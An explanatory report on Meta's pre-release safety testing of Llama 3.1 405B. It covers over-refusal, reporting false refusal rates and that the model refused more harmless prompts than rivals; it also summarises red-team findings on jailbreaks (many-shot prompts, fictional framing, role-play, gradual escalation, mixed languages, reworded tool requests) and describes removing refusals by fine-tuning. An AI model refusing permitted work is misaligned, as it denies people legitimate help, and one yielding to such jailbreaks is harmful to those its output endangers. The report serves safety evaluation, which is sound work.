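# Meta's safety testing of Llama 3.1 405B before its release in July 2024

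## What did Meta release in July 2024, and why did testing beforehand matter?

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released on 23 July 2024. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Meta released the model with open weights, meaning that it put all the weights online so that other people could download, run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models on their own servers and sold access to the output.

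Before releasing the model, Meta tested it for dangerous abilities. In a safety post published on release day, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the company wrote that it had found no "meaningful uplift" for people attempting cyberattacks or for people planning or carrying out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have, such as web search.

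### What was in the release

Meta published two versions of the 405B model, and the difference between them matters for nearly everything about the tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. This produced the base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not behave like an assistant and has not been trained to refuse anything. In post-training, Meta tuned the model over several rounds on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, with safety examples mixed in. The result is the chat version, here called the safety-tuned model, which refuses many harmful requests.

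Meta did not publish a third kind of model, the helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers use these models in-house to measure what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker might get out of o3 by tricking it. Anyone with a base model and enough computing power can make a helpful-only model. So a test in which the model refuses to help may reveal little about what a determined user could later get from the same weights.

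Pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model of 2023. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger thezvi wrote that this total was similar to those of earlier frontier models and below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature.

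The weights came with a licence, which Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reproduces on its download page. It lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must first ask Meta for permission. An attached policy forbids many uses, including developing weapons and writing malicious code. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) also announced that developers could now use the model's output to improve other models. Meta calls the model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disputes that use for Llama because the licence prohibits some purposes. Others object that Meta has not disclosed the training data.

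Meta released several filters alongside the models. Llama Guard 3 is a smaller language model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Prompt Guard looks for inputs designed to override a model's instructions, and Code Shield catches insecure code before it reaches a product. All of them are separate from the model, and whoever operates it decides whether to switch them on.

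### Was it really "frontier-level"?

Meta called Llama 3.1 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Meta's own benchmark figures mostly support this, if frontier-level means close to the leading models. The table gives percentage scores from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (HumanEval). Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was the earlier open-weight model closest in size.

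| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nemotron-4 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 | no score |
| MATH | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 41.1 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 73.2 |

Llama's gap to Nemotron is much larger than its gap to either closed model. Meta acknowledged that open models had until then mostly trailed closed ones. *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, called Llama 3.1 the first open-weight model, as far as its writers knew, to beat the best proprietary ones on several benchmarks. That is true, but some of the wins came on tests where every leading model scored near the maximum. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama scored 96.8%, against 96.1% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for Claude. On GPQA, where there was far more room to differ, it trailed Claude by eight points. Meta's human raters judged the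 model on a par with GPT-4o on English prompts, but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and reasoning.

The research group Epoch AI provides an outside check on Meta's numbers. Its page *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks models by a single index built from many benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its release it ranked third of the 67 models Epoch tracked. By late 2026 it had dropped to 162nd of 240, and the best model scored 173.

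The claim holds up reasonably well for its date, which made the safety tests more important. Earlier open-weight models were weaker than products that anyone could already use through a website, which gave some reassurance that publishing them added little risk. Llama 3.1 405B was about as capable as the best of those products, and people could run it without going through Meta.

### Why release was the last point of control

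A company that serves a model from its own machines can correct a mistake by monitoring how customers use the model, closing an account, adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and returned to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering it.

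In February 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, but within days someone posted the weights as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another. Meta got Hugging Face to take down copies and GitHub to remove a download script, but a torrent has no central host to complain to. In July 2024, Meta chose to distribute the weights of Llama 3.1 405B itself. Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. This binds people who fear a lawsuit, but it gives Meta no way to find a copy on a private machine, and it is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack with a biological weapon.

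The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes: hidden marks in a model's output, fingerprints that connect a modified model to its source, and inferring misuse from the abuse that companies observe on comparable closed systems. It rates these methods as underdeveloped, and the marks as harder to maintain once people have the weights.

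Casper and colleagues consider safeguard filters such as Llama Guard 3 trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model. The safety-tuned model's refusals take a little more work to remove because they are built into the weights, but further training on suitable examples removes them, and people have already published thousands of text models altered to remove refusals. Users of Llama 3.1 405B could also skip this step, because Meta had published the base model, which had never received refusal training.

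The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, however, that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and the worry is about the few who are highly motivated. The 405B model's size was a further obstacle in 2024. At full precision it needed 16 H100 chips across two machines, and even Meta's compressed version filled a whole server. Most people therefore rented access from cloud companies, which can choose to monitor their customers, so the loss of control was not quite total in practice. But a state or a well-funded group could buy the hardware, and hardware gets cheaper while the weights stay available.

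All of this applies to other open-weight models too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of such models, drawn from earlier work. Developers want them for three of these properties, which are wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run locally. The other two are that the original developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor use. Releasing the weights brings all five, but the original developer can still examine the model closely before publishing it.

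### Zuckerberg's case for publishing anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the opposing view in a letter on the day of the release. In one argument, quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that most concerns about AI involve unintentional harm, and that open systems should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them, as with open source software. This argument has some merit. Casper and colleagues, who focus mostly on the dangers, agree that open weights make independent safety research possible, and point to outsiders' work on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

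The analogy with software is weaker for deliberate misuse. When outsiders find a security flaw in an open source program, its maintainers fix it and users install the new version because the flaw endangers them. If outsiders find that Llama 3.1 405B gives useful help with an attack, Meta can publish a safer model, but attackers have good reason to keep using the old one.

A second argument, which Meta summarised in the release announcement, was that open models give more people access to the benefits of AI and keep power over it from concentrating in a few companies. Safety tests cannot show whether this is right, because it is a claim about benefits. A reader who finds it persuasive might accept some added risk of misuse in return.

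The third was that a model should be compared with what people can already find. Zuckerberg wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting question is whether a model facilitates more harm than a quick Google search. An experiment can test this by giving some people the internet and others the internet plus the model, then seeing who does better. Meta's uplift studies had roughly this form, so much of Zuckerberg's case rested on their results.

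Platformer found the letter convincing enough for models that could do little beyond repeating their training data, but doubted it would remain convincing once models could reason and carry out complex plans. Zuckerberg moved somewhat toward this view a year later, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing the risks of more advanced systems (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

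### The tests behind the claim

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and Meta's safety post describe these tests:

- **Human cyberattacks.** 62 volunteers from inside Meta attempted simulated hacking challenges, first with the internet alone and then with Llama 3.1 405B as well.
- **Automated cyberattacks.** The model tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on its own, to find and exploit flaws in software, and to deceive a simulated victim in conversation.
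- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a fictitious attack, some with the internet only and some with Llama 3 models too, and experts scored the plans.
- **Risks to people who build on the model.** Meta measured how often the model wrote insecure code, ran malicious code on request, or obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in its input.
- **Harmful content.** Meta put over 4,000 prompts per language or capability to the model and counted both harmful answers and needless refusals.
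- **Child safety and privacy.** Specialists probed for content that endangers children, and testers checked whether the model had memorised information about private individuals.

Alongside much of this work, Meta used red teaming, in which specialists in security, machine learning and particular languages tried to make the model produce harmful output. Any failures they found were informative, but it is harder to know what to conclude when such a search finds none. Meta concedes in its paper that no testing can be exhaustive and that skilled adversaries may find new ways around the model's safeguards.

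The value of a clean result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on both the model and the test procedure, so changing the procedure changes the number even when the model stays the same. For example, suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would expose the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the tester's estimate from 50% to about 9%. If it would expose the ability only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 47%, which is hardly enough to justify the test. To learn how often their procedure would expose the ability, testers need to try it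 on a model they know has it.

If testing fails to bring out a closed model's full capabilities, the developer can correct the mistake after the first misuse comes to light. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so its testers had to anticipate what other people could do with them in later years, with better tools, further training and no time limit.

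## What did Meta's red team and safety benchmarks look for?

Apart from weapons and hacking, much of Meta's safety work concerned how the chat version of the model answers when a user asks for something it should not provide. The results give a reasonable idea of what people would get from an app built on the safety-tuned model, but they are a poor guide to what someone could do with the weights.

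### The benchmarks and their two rates

Meta built its own benchmarks because public ones often lacked breadth and depth, and several of the model's new abilities had no adequate public test, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It based the risk categories on a list of 13 from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The list includes violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, bad specialist advice and indiscriminate weapons.

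People wrote two kinds of prompt for each category. Adversarial prompts are requests for harmful content, some of them blunt and others using a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Borderline prompts sound suspicious but are harmless, such as asking how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The 4,000-odd prompts for each language or capability include both kinds, and are a mix of single questions and longer conversations.

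Meta used the adversarial prompts to measure the violation rate, the share of answers that break its safety policy, and the borderline prompts to measure the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone, because any developer can lower the violation rate by making the model refuse more often. Meta points out that a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. Developers want a model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a drop in one rate with no change in the other is a sign of that.

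Meta's benchmark measures false refusals on borderline prompts that are hard on purpose, so a high rate does not mean that everyday users are wrongly refused that often. When Meta tested Llama 2 in 2023, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests but a far larger share of a borderline set.

To improve both rates, Meta trained the model on adversarial prompts with safe answers and on borderline prompts with helpful ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach similar safety, and Meta concluded that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Meta also found that safety training in English did not transfer easily to other languages, so it had to collect examples for each language.

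Meta compared the 405B model with two commercial systems, which it reached over the internet, and one open-weight model it ran itself. With the optional Llama Guard 3 filter switched on, the 405B model was at least as safe as the commercial systems in each language Meta supports, with a competitive false refusal rate. Without the filter, it violated the safety policy much less often than the open-weight model but refused more harmless prompts, so its lower violation rate may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

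Meta ran separate benchmarks for long inputs because Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens at once. This allows many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and then adds a new one. Meta trained the model on examples of safe answers that follow such material. It reports "effectively neutralizing" these attacks, even those with 256 examples, with little increase in false refusals on its other tests. It did not measure false refusals on the many-shot benchmark because it had no harmless counterpart to those prompts. A second benchmark gave the model a long document and asked questions that could put its contents to harmful use. The 405B model had fewer violations than either commercial system on both benchmarks, but it refused more often than one of them. In tests with web search, where Meta could compare it only with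 that one system, the 405B model again had fewer violations and more refusals.

### How the red team worked and what it found

The red team's job was to find problems that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team included specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning (the study of how to fool models), responsible AI and the enforcement of content rules, along with people who knew the languages and problems of particular markets. Experts from inside the company, and others from outside whom Meta does not name, helped map the most serious risks.

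The red team worked in repeated rounds during development. It started with single capabilities, then tested them in combination. It supplemented the manual work with software that held adversarial conversations automatically. Meta used the findings to write new benchmark prompts and training examples.

This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. If the same discoveries shape both the training data and the test, a good score partly shows that Meta fixed the problems it knew about. For its ratings of the model's general quality, Meta took care to keep the prompts from the teams building the model so that nobody could tune it to the test. Meta doesn't describe a similar separation for the safety benchmarks, though there may have been one.

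Meta's most general finding was that longer conversations produced more harmful output than single questions. Users were more likely to get harmful answers if they presented a request as fiction, gave the model a role to play, or started with something innocent and escalated in small steps. Once the model began producing harmful text, it often continued. Meta expected this to become a bigger problem as models handle longer conversations. A year earlier, it had found that multi-turn conversations also drew more unsafe answers from Llama 2 and its competitors.

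Testers also found that mixing several languages in one conversation could easily produce more violations than using one. The model also refused less reliably in languages with little training data, but its answers in them were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. That is a fair qualification for 2024, but it would not apply to a model that wrote those languages well. Slang and local references sometimes produced answers that looked harmful at first, but the testers then saw that the model had misunderstood the reference.

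Tools such as web search added another way around the model's refusals. The model might decline to discuss a subject but still search for it, and a user could then use the results. Testers also got early versions to run a harmful tool request by bundling it with harmless ones or by rewording it until the model complied.

Meta says that some of the tool problems affected early versions of the model, which suggests that it fixed them. It does not say this about the conversational weaknesses, and it reports that several of those attacks worked across successive versions, particularly in combination. Meta does not say which of them still worked on the released version, or how often.

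### Child safety and memorised text

For Llama 3.1, specialists ran new in-depth sessions on child safety in which they pursued set objectives by several routes, and content specialists took account of differences between markets. Meta used the findings in its benchmarks and in further training. In its safety post, Meta also commits to principles published by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which include keeping child abuse material out of training data.

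Meta published no results from these sessions. Keeping the methods private makes sense because they would help offenders, but that reason applies less to a count of findings or a rate. In separate results, using Llama Guard 3 to filter both prompts and answers reduced English-language violations in the child sexual exploitation category by 59%. So without the filter, the safety-tuned model gave some answers that broke the policy, and about two in five of them still got through with it.

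Meta tested whether the model had memorised passages from its training data, because it might then reproduce someone's personal details or a copyrighted text word for word. Meta sampled passages from the data, gave the model the opening of each, and checked whether its output contained the exact continuation. The 405B model's output did so in 1.13% of cases with English passages of 50 tokens, and in 3.91% with passages of 1,000 tokens across all languages.

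Meta calls these rates low and roughly on par with those of Llama 2 models of equivalent size. For the 70B models, the English figures were 0.60% for Llama 3 and 0.47% for Llama 2. Llama 2 had no model close in size to the 405B, and memorisation rose with size. The 8B model reproduced 0.26% of such passages, less than a quarter of the 405B model's rate. Meta also acknowledges that counting only exact matches is a limitation. The test would not count a copy with one changed word, and a better choice of opening might recover more.

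These figures cover training text in general and do not show how much of the reproduced text was sensitive. Meta separately tried to extract information about private individuals, by hand and with AI assistance, and took steps to reduce what it found, but again gave no numbers. The verbatim tests have an advantage over most of the other tests because Meta ran them on the pre-trained models, before any safety tuning, so they measure memorization in the weights themselves.

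### What Llama Guard 3 added

Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, can check the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both. Meta found that checking both reduced the 405B model's violations in English by 86% but increased its false refusals by 102%.

Both figures are relative to the same model without the filter. Meta shows the underlying rates only in bar charts without printed values, so the calculations below use two invented starting points. Each row assumes 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 borderline prompts.

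| Assumed rates without the filter | Violations, before and after | False refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% violations, 20% false refusals | 50 → 7 | 200 → 404 |
| 20% violations, 2% false refusals | 200 → 28 | 20 → 40 |

In the first case, the filter stops 43 harmful answers and turns away 204 more harmless requests. In the second, it stops 172 harmful answers and turns away about 20 more harmless requests. The percentage changes are the same, but many developers would reject the filter in the first case and hardly any would in the second. The 102% increase implies only that the model originally wrongly refused fewer than half of the borderline prompts, because otherwise the new rate would exceed 100%.

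In English, checking only answers seems to offer a better trade-off than checking only prompts. Checking answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%, while checking prompts cut violations by 76% and raised false refusals by 95%. According to NVIDIA's page for the successor model, Llama Guard 4, the two differ because a filter on answers gives the main model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt and intervenes only if the model fails to do so.

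The filter was less effective in languages other than English. With both checks on, violations fell by 77% in German but by only 48% in Italian and 51% in Thai. The average across all eight languages was 65%, Meta's headline figure. Refusals also rose less outside English, by between 27% and 62%.

Meta broke down by type of harm how much its filter changed the rate of English violations. For indiscriminate weapons, the category that covers chemical and biological ones, the change was 0% at every filter setting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains in a footnote that the violation rates were not necessarily zero, but were too low for this test to measure. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the model never gave a harmful answer about weapons, or that the filter had no effect on such answers.

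Meta does not give the number of prompts per category, so it is unclear how low a rate must be to be "too low to measure". If half of 4,000 prompts were adversarial and Meta spread them evenly over 13 categories, each category would have about 150 adversarial prompts. Seeing no violations in 150 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 2%. This rate would measure how often the safety-tuned model answers prompts like Meta's, not how much it knows about weapons.

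The results for the other categories may also be based on small numbers. For hate, the three filter settings cut violations by 36%, 82% and 91%, which match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11. For child sexual exploitation, the reductions were 53%, 47% and 59%, which match 9, 8 and 10 out of 17. Larger counts could round to the same percentages, so these counts are only a guess. But if the filter did stop 10 of 11 hateful answers, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%.

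### How far outsiders can rely on the results

Meta acknowledges the main limitation, which is that nobody outside the company can reproduce the numbers because the benchmarks are internal. It therefore withholds the competitors' names. This is considerate towards the competitors, but readers can learn very little from the comparison because they can't tell whether those systems were among the best available.

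Meta could have reported results on public test sets next to its own, at least for plain English questions. It did so for its filter, Llama Guard 3, which matched its predecessor's overall score on the public set XSTest with fewer false alarms, according to the model card reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. For the 405B model itself, MLCommons provides a partial outside check with its French-language benchmark, which rates the chat version "Good", the middle of five grades.

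The red team's work is even harder to assess. Meta doesn't say how many testers took part or how many hours they worked, and it doesn't list the problems that remained at release. It disclosed more about Llama 2. In 2023 it reported that more than 350 people had taken part, and that over several rounds the successful attacks they found on the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked before. Meta also named the competing models and explained that three people rated each answer, with the majority deciding whether it was a violation. The testing itself probably improved with Llama 3, since the benchmarks were larger than the roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts of 2023 and covered more languages and abilities, but Meta published less information for judging it.

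Even complete figures would describe only the product as Meta released it, since further training can remove the refusals without removing the underlying knowledge. The red team concentrated on attacks through prompts, which Meta considered closer to likely real-world use. This is a reasonable choice for a company whose customers type into a chat window, and it also suits careless or impulsive misuse of an open-weight model, but it leaves out people who alter the weights or start from the base model.

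Meta needed many examples of unsafe answers to train Llama Guard 3. Its engineers got more of them by wording prompts so that a language model would not refuse.

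## Did Llama 3.1 405B help people break into computers?

Meta's benchmarks counted harmful answers but didn't measure whether those answers would help anybody do harm. A long reply about hacking may be wrong, or may repeat information from the first page of search results. So Meta also asked 62 of its own employees to break into practice computers, and compared how far they got with and without Llama 3.1 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Meta's cybersecurity tests published the day the model was released, describes the study and its weaknesses in detail.

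### How the study worked

Meta advertised the study in employee interest groups, some about security and some not, and 141 people volunteered. To take part, they had to be full-time employees in a country where Meta had approved the research, and they had to know how to use a Linux terminal, a window for typing commands. Of the 97 who qualified, Meta scheduled 85, and 62 completed the session.

Meta counted half of the 62 participants as experts because they reported experience such as professional break-in testing, hacking competitions or practical hacking certificates. It counted everyone else as a novice, whatever their job, so even the novices were technical staff at a large technology company who were already comfortable with a command line. A would-be criminal without that background might gain more from the model's help, or might gain nothing because they couldn't use its answers.

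In the first hour, participants attacked one computer using web search but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent a second hour attacking a different computer using web search and the 405B model. Both targets came from Hack The Box, a service that hosts deliberately vulnerable machines for practice, and its users mostly rated them in the three easiest of ten difficulty levels. Meta randomly assigned half of each group to start with one machine and half with the other. Otherwise, an easier second machine could have looked like help from the model.

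Participants used an "unmoderated" version of the model in a chat window. The window was not connected to the machines, so participants had to copy commands and results back and forth. Meta did not tell them which model it was or how much to use it.

The study divided an attack into four phases:

1. finding out which services the target was running
2. identifying a possible way in
3. using it to run commands on the target
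4. gaining full control of the machine

Participants recorded their own times. The study lead then read the logs of what they typed, corrected the times, and removed any phase that did not meet written criteria. This check makes the counts much more reliable than self-reports alone.

### What happened

The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model than without it. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

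| Measure | 31 novices | 31 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | +22% | −6% |
| p-value for the difference between the two hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model | 22 | 17 |
| Said the model helped "quite a bit" or "a lot" | 16 | 12 |
| Said the model reduced their mental effort | 22 | 13 |

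The p-values come from a log-rank test, a standard way to compare how quickly two groups reach an event, in this case completing a phase. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The novices' p-value was 0.34, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three even if the second hour were no different from the first.

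Nine minutes is a large saving in a one-hour exercise, but the figure covers only people who reached the same checkpoint both with and without the model. It excludes anyone who reached a checkpoint only with the model, where the model would have helped most, and anyone who reached it only without the model. This is also how experts could be slightly faster on comparable phases while completing fewer phases overall. Wan and colleagues add that the phases novices completed faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

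The novices liked the model more than the counts would suggest. Of the 31, 22 (71%) said they learned faster or more efficiently with it. Experts were less enthusiastic. One said the model was good at evaluating next steps but poor at choosing a specific exploit, and another found that its tendency to offer help slowed the work down. After Meta corrected for the number of questions, the only statistically significant favourable result was that novices reported lower mental effort.

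These opinions are weak evidence that the model actually helped. People who saved more time with the model gave it only slightly better reviews, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper is also inconsistent about one question. According to its text, 42% of experts found the model's suggestions useful at least half the time, but the counts in its table work out to 61%.

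### The model always came second

Every participant worked for an hour without the model, then for an hour with it. By the second session, they had already practiced attacking a similar machine with the same tools. Any improvement could have come from the model, the practice, or both, and the cause can't be determined from this study.

The seven extra phases that the novices completed are the combined effect of having the model and being on a second attempt. The model could have added all seven, or it could equally have added two and practice the other five. It could also have added ten while something about the second hour reduced the total by three.

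The last case is possible because S includes disadvantages as well as practice. Wan and colleagues mention that sessions sometimes overran, so people with meetings may have felt rushed by the end. Participants also knew that Meta was watching. One said that waiting for the model to finish its answers, so that the observers would have complete output, slowed the work. An example in the paper shows an answer taking 37 seconds to appear. Twenty such answers would take about 12 minutes of the hour.

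For the novices, practice probably outweighed these drawbacks. Meta chose machines that called for different attacks, which limits what people could carry over, but getting used to the tools and the form of the exercise should help a beginner. Although some early sessions ran late, everyone got the full hour in each stage. If practice did help more than the drawbacks hurt, the 22% overstates the model's effect. That would be in Meta's favour, because the study found no significant uplift despite a bias towards finding it.

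The difference between novices and experts could have come from the model or from practice. A chatbot that knows the basics might help novices but be of no use to experts. But novices also have more to learn from an hour's practice than professionals do, so practice alone would produce the same pattern. The experts' results are also harder to interpret because the model went offline between the two stages of one session, and seven of the 31 experts did their second hour on a later day.

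Randomising whether participants used the model in the first or second hour would have dealt with most of this. Suppose half had used the model in the first hour and worked without it in the second. Their change between the hours would be S − M, and the other half's would be S + M. Subtracting the first change from the second removes S and leaves 2M. In a hacking experiment documented by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, two groups met the control and treatment versions of each challenge in opposite orders. Meta had already randomised the order of the machines, and could have randomised the order of the tools as well without recruiting more people.

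Even with that design, people who used the model first might remember what it taught them and do better in the hour without it, which would make the model look less useful than it was. Using separate groups, one with the model and one without, avoids this problem but requires more participants, because people differ a lot in skill and nobody serves as their own comparison.

With separate groups, Meta could also have easily added a third group that used an ordinary commercial chatbot. Meta compared its model with web search alone, as Zuckerberg's letter suggested, but in July 2024 people could already use GPT-4o or Claude. If those services would help a user, the 405B model may have added less than it did over web search. It could have added more if they would refuse the user's requests, and a third group would have helped to show which case mattered.

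### How large an effect could the study have missed?

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there was no effect, or that the study was too small to distinguish a real effect from chance. Looking at the range of effects that would fit the data helps in judging which is more likely.

Meta gives no such range for the novices, but its counts allow a rough one. This calculation is not Meta's. The 31 novices had four phases each, so they could have completed 124 phases per hour. They completed 32 in the first hour, which is 26%, and 39 in the second, which is 31%. The difference is between 5 and 6 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

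√(0.26 × 0.74 / 124 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 124) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points

The 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about −6 to +17 points, or from 7 fewer phases than in the first hour to 21 more. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small decrease in the number of phases novices completed, or an increase of about two-thirds.

The calculation treats all 124 phases as independent trials, but one person's phases tend to succeed or fail together, because someone who never finds a way in cannot complete the later phases. This makes the true uncertainty larger. Comparing each person's two hours could reduce it, but the published totals aren't enough to do that. The same rough method gives a p-value of about 0.32, close to the 0.34 from Meta's own test, so the interval is probably not far off. The interval is for the difference between the two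 hours, so it includes any effect of practice.

Novices completed an average of about one phase each without the model and one and a quarter with it. If seven of the 31 had each completed one more phase, that would account for the whole increase.

If the model really did let novices complete 22% more phases, a study of this size would get a statistically significant result only about one time in six, on the same rough assumptions. This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and the usual target is 80%. Reaching that target would take around 250 novices. With 31, the study had 80% power only for a much larger effect, of about 60% more phases.

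Wan and colleagues wrote that they had expected results to vary a lot between people, but that a shortage of supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts kept the study smaller than they wanted. They noted in their summary table that it could detect only large effects. Other studies of uplift have had the same problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, reports a pilot study that lacked the power to reach significance.

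The most reassuring result for Meta is that none of the 31 novices took full control of a machine, even with easy targets and a leading model's help. But that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The hour limit also matters, because a real attacker can spend days on a target and try many others.

### How Meta described the result

Meta described this result most cautiously in the paper's appendix and more confidently in its announcement. According to the appendix, "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or some bias in the design.

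In the main text, Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" for both groups and conclude that any benefits to novices were marginal and inconsistent. The results in the appendix do not support a claim this strong, because a 22% increase would not be negligible if it were real, and the study could not establish whether it was.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "insignificant uplift" for both novices and experts. A statistician would take this to mean that the difference was not statistically significant, but most other people would think it was too small to matter.

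In its public statement, Meta listed its four tests of the model's use in cyberattacks and wrote that across all of them it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in actor abilities". Only one of the four, the 62-person study, measured the abilities of human attackers. In the others, the model worked by itself or tried to deceive a simulated victim. The 62-person study was therefore the main evidence for Meta's claim about what people could do.

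The statement is literally true, since Meta did not detect a meaningful uplift. But readers also need to know how large an uplift the tests would have detected, and the post does not say this or define "meaningful". It would have been more accurate to say that the study found no significant difference but could easily have missed a moderate one. The model card that people see when they download the weights, as reproduced on Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* page, describes what the hacking study investigated but omits the result.

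Some press coverage treated the lack of a significant result as a positive finding. VentureBeat's *Top five strategies from Meta's CyberSecEval 3 to combat weaponized LLMs* said this result supported the view that models do not consistently improve performance in complex cyber operations without human intervention. But a human did the hacking throughout the study, so it did not test how models perform without one.

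### Stronger studies since 2024

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best later experiment of this kind. The research organisation RAND ran it for Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. About half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI. Because the groups were separate, practice could not be mistaken for help from the models.

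Despite a year of progress, the results were fairly close to Meta's. The study included three complete attacks, and differences in completion rates were mostly not significant. Very few people completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either.

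Aguirre and colleagues say they have only limited evidence that novices benefited more. Their result is still in the same direction as Meta's 22%, and this time practice cannot explain it. They also found that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Any gain by Meta's novices must also have come before the last phase of an attack, because none of them finished it.

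In one respect, Meta's study was better suited to a model with open weights. RAND measured the help that people could get from commercial products with their safeguards on. Half of the RAND participants who had AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Someone using a model that does not refuse would avoid those delays, so the RAND figures may understate how much AI would help them.

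A smaller experiment did find a significant benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave some of their 38 novices code written by mid-2025 models. Those novices got about 0.88 steps further on average than the ones with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A separate task-by-task comparison found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant, probably because there were only eight tasks. Giving beginners working code is also a different kind of help from letting them question a chatbot, and may well be more useful to them.

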